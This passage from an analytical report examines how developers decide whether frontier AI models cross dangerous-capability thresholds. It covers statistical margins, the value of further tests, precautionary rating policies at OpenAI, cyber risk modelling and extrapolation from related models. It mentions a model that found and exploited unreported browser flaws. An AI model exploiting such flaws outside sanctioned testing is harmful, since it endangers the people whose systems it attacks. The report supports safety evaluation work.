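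If the standard deviation is too small, the margin will be too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warns that this can happen with a common way of calculating intervals, which resamples a model's attempts at each problem. If a model passes four of ten problems on every attempt and fails the other six on every attempt, resampling always gives 40% and the interval has no width. This method doesn't account for the different score that ten other problems might have produced.

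Developers also build in margins in less visible ways. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. Margins like these are useful, but if a developer adds several without recording them, nobody can tell how cautious the final decision is.

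### When another test is worth its price

A further test is worth running only if some result would change the decision. Suppose that wrongly leaving model T without safeguards is 20 times as bad as wrongly imposing them. If T has a 12% chance of being above the threshold, it should get safeguards, and the expected loss from that choice is 0.88 times the loss from wrongly imposing them. Even a perfect test could only remove this expected loss, so no test can be worth more than that.

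To estimate the value of a real test, the evaluator can assume for simplicity that T's true success rate is either 25% or 50%, with a 12% chance that it is 50%. The binomial formula then gives the expected loss from the mistakes that remain after the test.

| Further long exercises | Omit safeguards if T completes | Expected cost of mistakes | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not applicable | 0.88 | 0 |
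| 10 | At most 2 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 20 | At most 6 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

If unnecessary safeguards would cost $10 million, the first ten exercises are worth up to $3.3 million and the next ten are worth up to another $2.2 million.

The value of testing depends heavily on the cost ratio and is highest when the decision is close. At a ratio of 200, ten exercises are worth less than 0.03, because T would get safeguards anyway unless it failed all ten. At a ratio of 2, they are worth about 0.08, because T would go without safeguards unless it completed at least five.

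OpenAI's framework has a similar structure. The company first runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. These tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that the model may have reached a dangerous level. An internal safety group can then decide whether the threshold has been crossed or ask for "deep dives", such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends keeping costly tests for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. This saves money, but if poor elicitation makes a model's automated scores too low, the model may never get the expensive test that would reveal the mistake.

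A test also takes time. If T is not yet in use, the delay is one of the drawbacks of testing. If T is already in use, the developer can impose safeguards immediately and remove them if the results are reassuring.

### Acting on suspicion or waiting for proof

Developers seldom calculate how bad it would be to wrongly omit safeguards compared with wrongly imposing them, but they tend to follow one of two policies that imply an answer. Under the first, they treat a model as above the threshold unless the evidence rules this out. If "rules out" means a chance below 5%, the policy implies that wrongly omitting safeguards is 19 times as bad as wrongly imposing them. Under the second, they treat a model as above the threshold only if they have positive evidence that it is. If that means a chance of at least 95%, the policy implies that wrongly imposing safeguards is 19 times as bad as wrongly omitting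 them, which would be hard to defend for a threshold that concerns mass casualties.

The policies also create different incentives, because a developer that wants to avoid safeguards has to test its model thoroughly under the first policy but can avoid them by testing very little under the second.

The argument for requiring evidence is that precaution also harms people, including security staff whose legitimate work it blocks. Vanschoren warns that overly broad labels could burden smaller developers disproportionately. A precautionary rating also becomes less informative as more models receive it, because it no longer distinguishes a model that has a dangerous capability from one that hasn't been tested well enough.

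OpenAI has used the first policy repeatedly. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer, as High for biological and chemical risk, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system met the threshold of meaningfully helping a novice create severe biological harm. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as the kind of precaution other developers should adopt. An outside analysis, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, notes that the agent scored about the same as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests, and that OpenAI was for the first time relying on its safeguards to claim that a system was safe.

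OpenAI then carried the High rating in this area over to GPT-5's reasoning model, again without definitive evidence, and did the same with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Carrying over a High rating is much easier to justify than carrying over a finding of safety. It also takes less work over time because the developer can reuse many of the safeguards it has already built.

GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks. After studying past incidents, OpenAI had concluded that severe harm required three skills: finding serious flaws, carrying out a whole attack, and doing so consistently. It chose one test for each skill. A model that failed any test could not be High, but one that passed all three might still be unable to cause severe harm, because the tests left out obstacles such as active defenders and the clutter of a real network. GPT-5.3-Codex passed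 all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High.

This method is sound only if each test is necessary for the dangerous ability and the pass mark allows for chance. GPT-5.2-Codex, the new model's predecessor, had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measured with CVE-Bench, a set of attacks on web applications. It scored 87% and the new model scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three of the 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. If that test decided the matter, a reasonable safety margin would have put both models in the same category.

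Astra is the clearest case of further tests confirming a suspicion. OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating in August 2026, and by 1 September it had enough evidence for one. OpenAI reports that in its new test of recent browser flaws, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before, which is part of the definition of Critical. The precaution delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

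One confirmed suspicion isn't enough to show how often the policy is right. The ratings of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex did not establish whether those models had the ability, so neither rating counts as a success or a false alarm.

Astra also shows that a developer can apply some safeguards without applying all of them. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting further development at Critical until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August, when Critical was only a possibility, OpenAI paused just the work that did not meet its stricter controls. The decision rule supports this kind of partial response because some safeguards are more burdensome than others. Measures that are light and easy to reverse can be worthwhile at a 5% chance, while the most burdensome are worthwhile only at a much higher chance.

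By November, OpenAI was going further, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and another before release. The company acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

### From capability to harm

So far, somebody has had to supply a number for the harm that would result from wrongly omitting safeguards. A quantitative risk model is meant to calculate that number. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that capability scores are inputs to such a model and cannot replace its output, because they leave out who the attackers are, what they target and how an attack leads to damage. The paper's approach combines scenarios, which trace each step from a hazard to a harm, with estimates of how likely and how serious each scenario is.

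A simple version for cyberattacks is

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts each × chance of success × damage per success.

In an invented example, 200 groups each attempt ten attacks a year, and a successful attack does $500,000 of damage. Each attack has four steps, with success rates of 40%, 50%, 50% and 80%, so 8% of attacks succeed and the expected harm is $80 million a year. Suppose a model above T's threshold would raise the success rates of the first and third steps to 60%. Then 14.4% of attacks would succeed, and the expected harm would be $144 million a year, an increase of $64 million.

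If safeguards would prevent 90% of that increase, they are worth up to

0.118 × 0.9 × $64 million ≈ $6.8 million a year

at T's current chance of being above the threshold.

The estimate's weak point is inferring the success rate of a step in a real attack from a test score. Modellers usually ask security experts how likely an attacker would be to complete the step with help from an AI model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. Supporters say that such narrow questions are easier to answer than one about total damage, and that they ensure all the experts consider the same scenario. The finished risk model also shows which step contributes most to the risk, so a critic can challenge one number instead of the whole conclusion.

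Critics reply that benchmark scores are weak evidence of a powerful model's effects, and that experts who know what the model can do would estimate the damage better if asked about it directly. A fixed formula can also miss the most important effects. In the example, if the higher success rate made attacks more profitable and the groups attempted 50% more of them, the increase in harm would be $136 million instead of $64 million. If defenders responded quickly, the increase could be close to zero. No test of the AI model measures either reaction. The formula can also hide disagreement when experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total.

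The critics seem right that a benchmark score alone isn't enough to calculate risk. Touzet and colleagues themselves list validated links between laboratory tests and real-world risk as future work. But a decision about safeguards assumes some level of likely harm, even if nobody writes it down. For now, a risk model is most useful for finding which assumptions would change the decision, and for comparing its total with the experts' direct estimates. If the two are far apart, the evaluator should look for a missing step.

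There is also a limit to how much this decision should depend on expected costs. Touzet and colleagues studied five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm requirements to prevent outcomes they will not accept. They add that it is hard to guarantee that AI will meet such requirements, because developers cannot trace a model's behaviour back to a design as engineers can with an aircraft.

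### Conditions for a defensible extrapolation

An evaluator who wants to omit safeguards on the strength of related models should be able to show six things.

1. The threshold corresponds to a result that the method can predict. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that METR does not present as its own recommendation, illustrates one such threshold for cyberattacks: success half the time on challenges that take a typical expert eight hours.
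2. The references took the costly tests themselves, under matching conditions, and the target falls within their range.
3. There is a reason to expect the target to succeed and fail for the same reasons as the references, and no known change in training or tools that would break the relation.
4. The method has predicted past models at the frontier, and the estimate includes the errors it made.
5. At least a few direct tests close to the danger, with serious elicitation, agree with the prediction.
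6. The decision stays the same across all plausible sizes of transfer error, with a margin that fits the costs.

An evaluator who wants to impose safeguards needs much less evidence. If the harm would be severe, a plausible reason to think the model might be above the threshold is enough, and any of the six failures can be such a reason.

T meets the first two conditions and arguably the third. Its four successes in ten are compatible with the prediction, but the method's latest predictions in the back-test were all too low. With a cost ratio of 20, T also fails the sixth condition, because its chance of being above the threshold stays below the 4.8% cut-off only if the transfer error is small. The developer should impose safeguards for now and pay for more long exercises.

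The conditions are easier to meet in some situations than in others.

| Target | Support for omitting safeguards | What the evaluator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller sibling of a fully tested model | Strong | Check that it got no extra training in the dangerous field |
| Minor update | Moderate | Run light tests and some long ones, and compare with the last fully tested model |
| Successor with a new training method | Weak | Run the costly tests on the model itself |
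| Another developer's model, with little access | Very weak | Obtain access, or assume the model could be above the threshold |

The estimate is safest to rely on for a smaller sibling, because its parent provides a plausible upper bound. OpenAI's framework ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for models that the company distils, fine-tunes or quantizes (stores with less precise numbers, to make them cheaper to run) from a parent below the High capability threshold, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. This is reasonable for quantizing, which adds no new skill, but much less so for fine-tuning, which could teach the model what its parent lacked.

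The reliability of an estimate for a minor update depends on how far the previous model was from the threshold. The two Codex models were closely related and had similar scores, but they received different cyber ratings.

If a successor is trained with a new method and related models predict that it will be above the threshold, the developer should still act on that prediction. But the developer should put little trust in a prediction that it will be below the threshold, since the first reasoning models were two to three units stronger than predicted from related models.

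An outsider with little access to a rival's model cannot match the harness, switch off refusals or find out how the developer trained it. Public scores may still show that the model is *at least* as capable as some reference. That can justify a warning or a request for access, but public scores cannot rule out dangerous capabilities.

### When an estimate expires

An estimate applies to one version of a model, with certain tools, at a certain time. METR's example framework lists events that should trigger a new round of light tests during development:

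- a doubling of effective compute
- the end of each phase of later training
- access for new teams
- new tools
- use of the model in important internal operations
- new abilities on benchmarks.

The framework requires a full assessment before release and again whenever something material changes. For a developer's most capable models on the market, it also requires one at least every six months. It allows exceptions if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model will come out within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk.

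The first exception needs care because a model's weights can stay the same while people find better ways to use it. The developer cannot know that the model's capabilities are unchanged without trying the new methods. For this reason, OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities and commits the company to watching for better techniques.

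The evaluator can turn this into an expiry date. Suppose a model's estimated success rate on the long exercises is 23%, or −1.21 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.52. A cost ratio of 20 requires a margin of 0.87 below the threshold, so the model has 0.34 to spare. If better prompts and tools add 0.05 a month, the spare margin lasts

0.34 / 0.05 ≈ 7 months.

A new harness that added 0.4 would end it immediately. The monthly figure is a guess until somebody measures it. An evaluator can do this by rerunning an old reference model every few months with the best current tools.

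### What a reviewer needs to see

OpenAI's framework promises to publish the scope of its tests, the capability results and the reasons for a release decision, though it may shorten or remove details to protect safety or intellectual property. For an estimate based on related models, that leaves out much of what a reviewer needs. The report should also state:

- the exact version of the target and the result that would have crossed the threshold
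- the references, why the evaluator chose them, and which plausible ones were left out
- the result of every attempt at every task, along with the test conditions
- how hard the evaluator tried to elicit the ability, and whether success was still rising with more computing power
- the size of the transfer error, where it came from, and whether the evaluator fixed it before seeing the direct results
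- the record of past predictions, including the misses
- the chance of being above the threshold under several assumptions, and the cost ratio behind the decision
- the changes that would end the estimate's validity, and the latest date for a new one.

With this information, a reviewer could recalculate T's 12%, replace the transfer error of 0.8 with another figure and see whether the decision changes. Some of the information, particularly transcripts of successful attacks, could help attackers. A developer can give that part to a government institute or an independent evaluator and publish the rest.

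InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in late 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a set capability limit. The limit would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI published its own models' values, but nobody else can verify them because they come from internal code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. An evaluator could not safely use such values to apply a result from one developer's model to another's.
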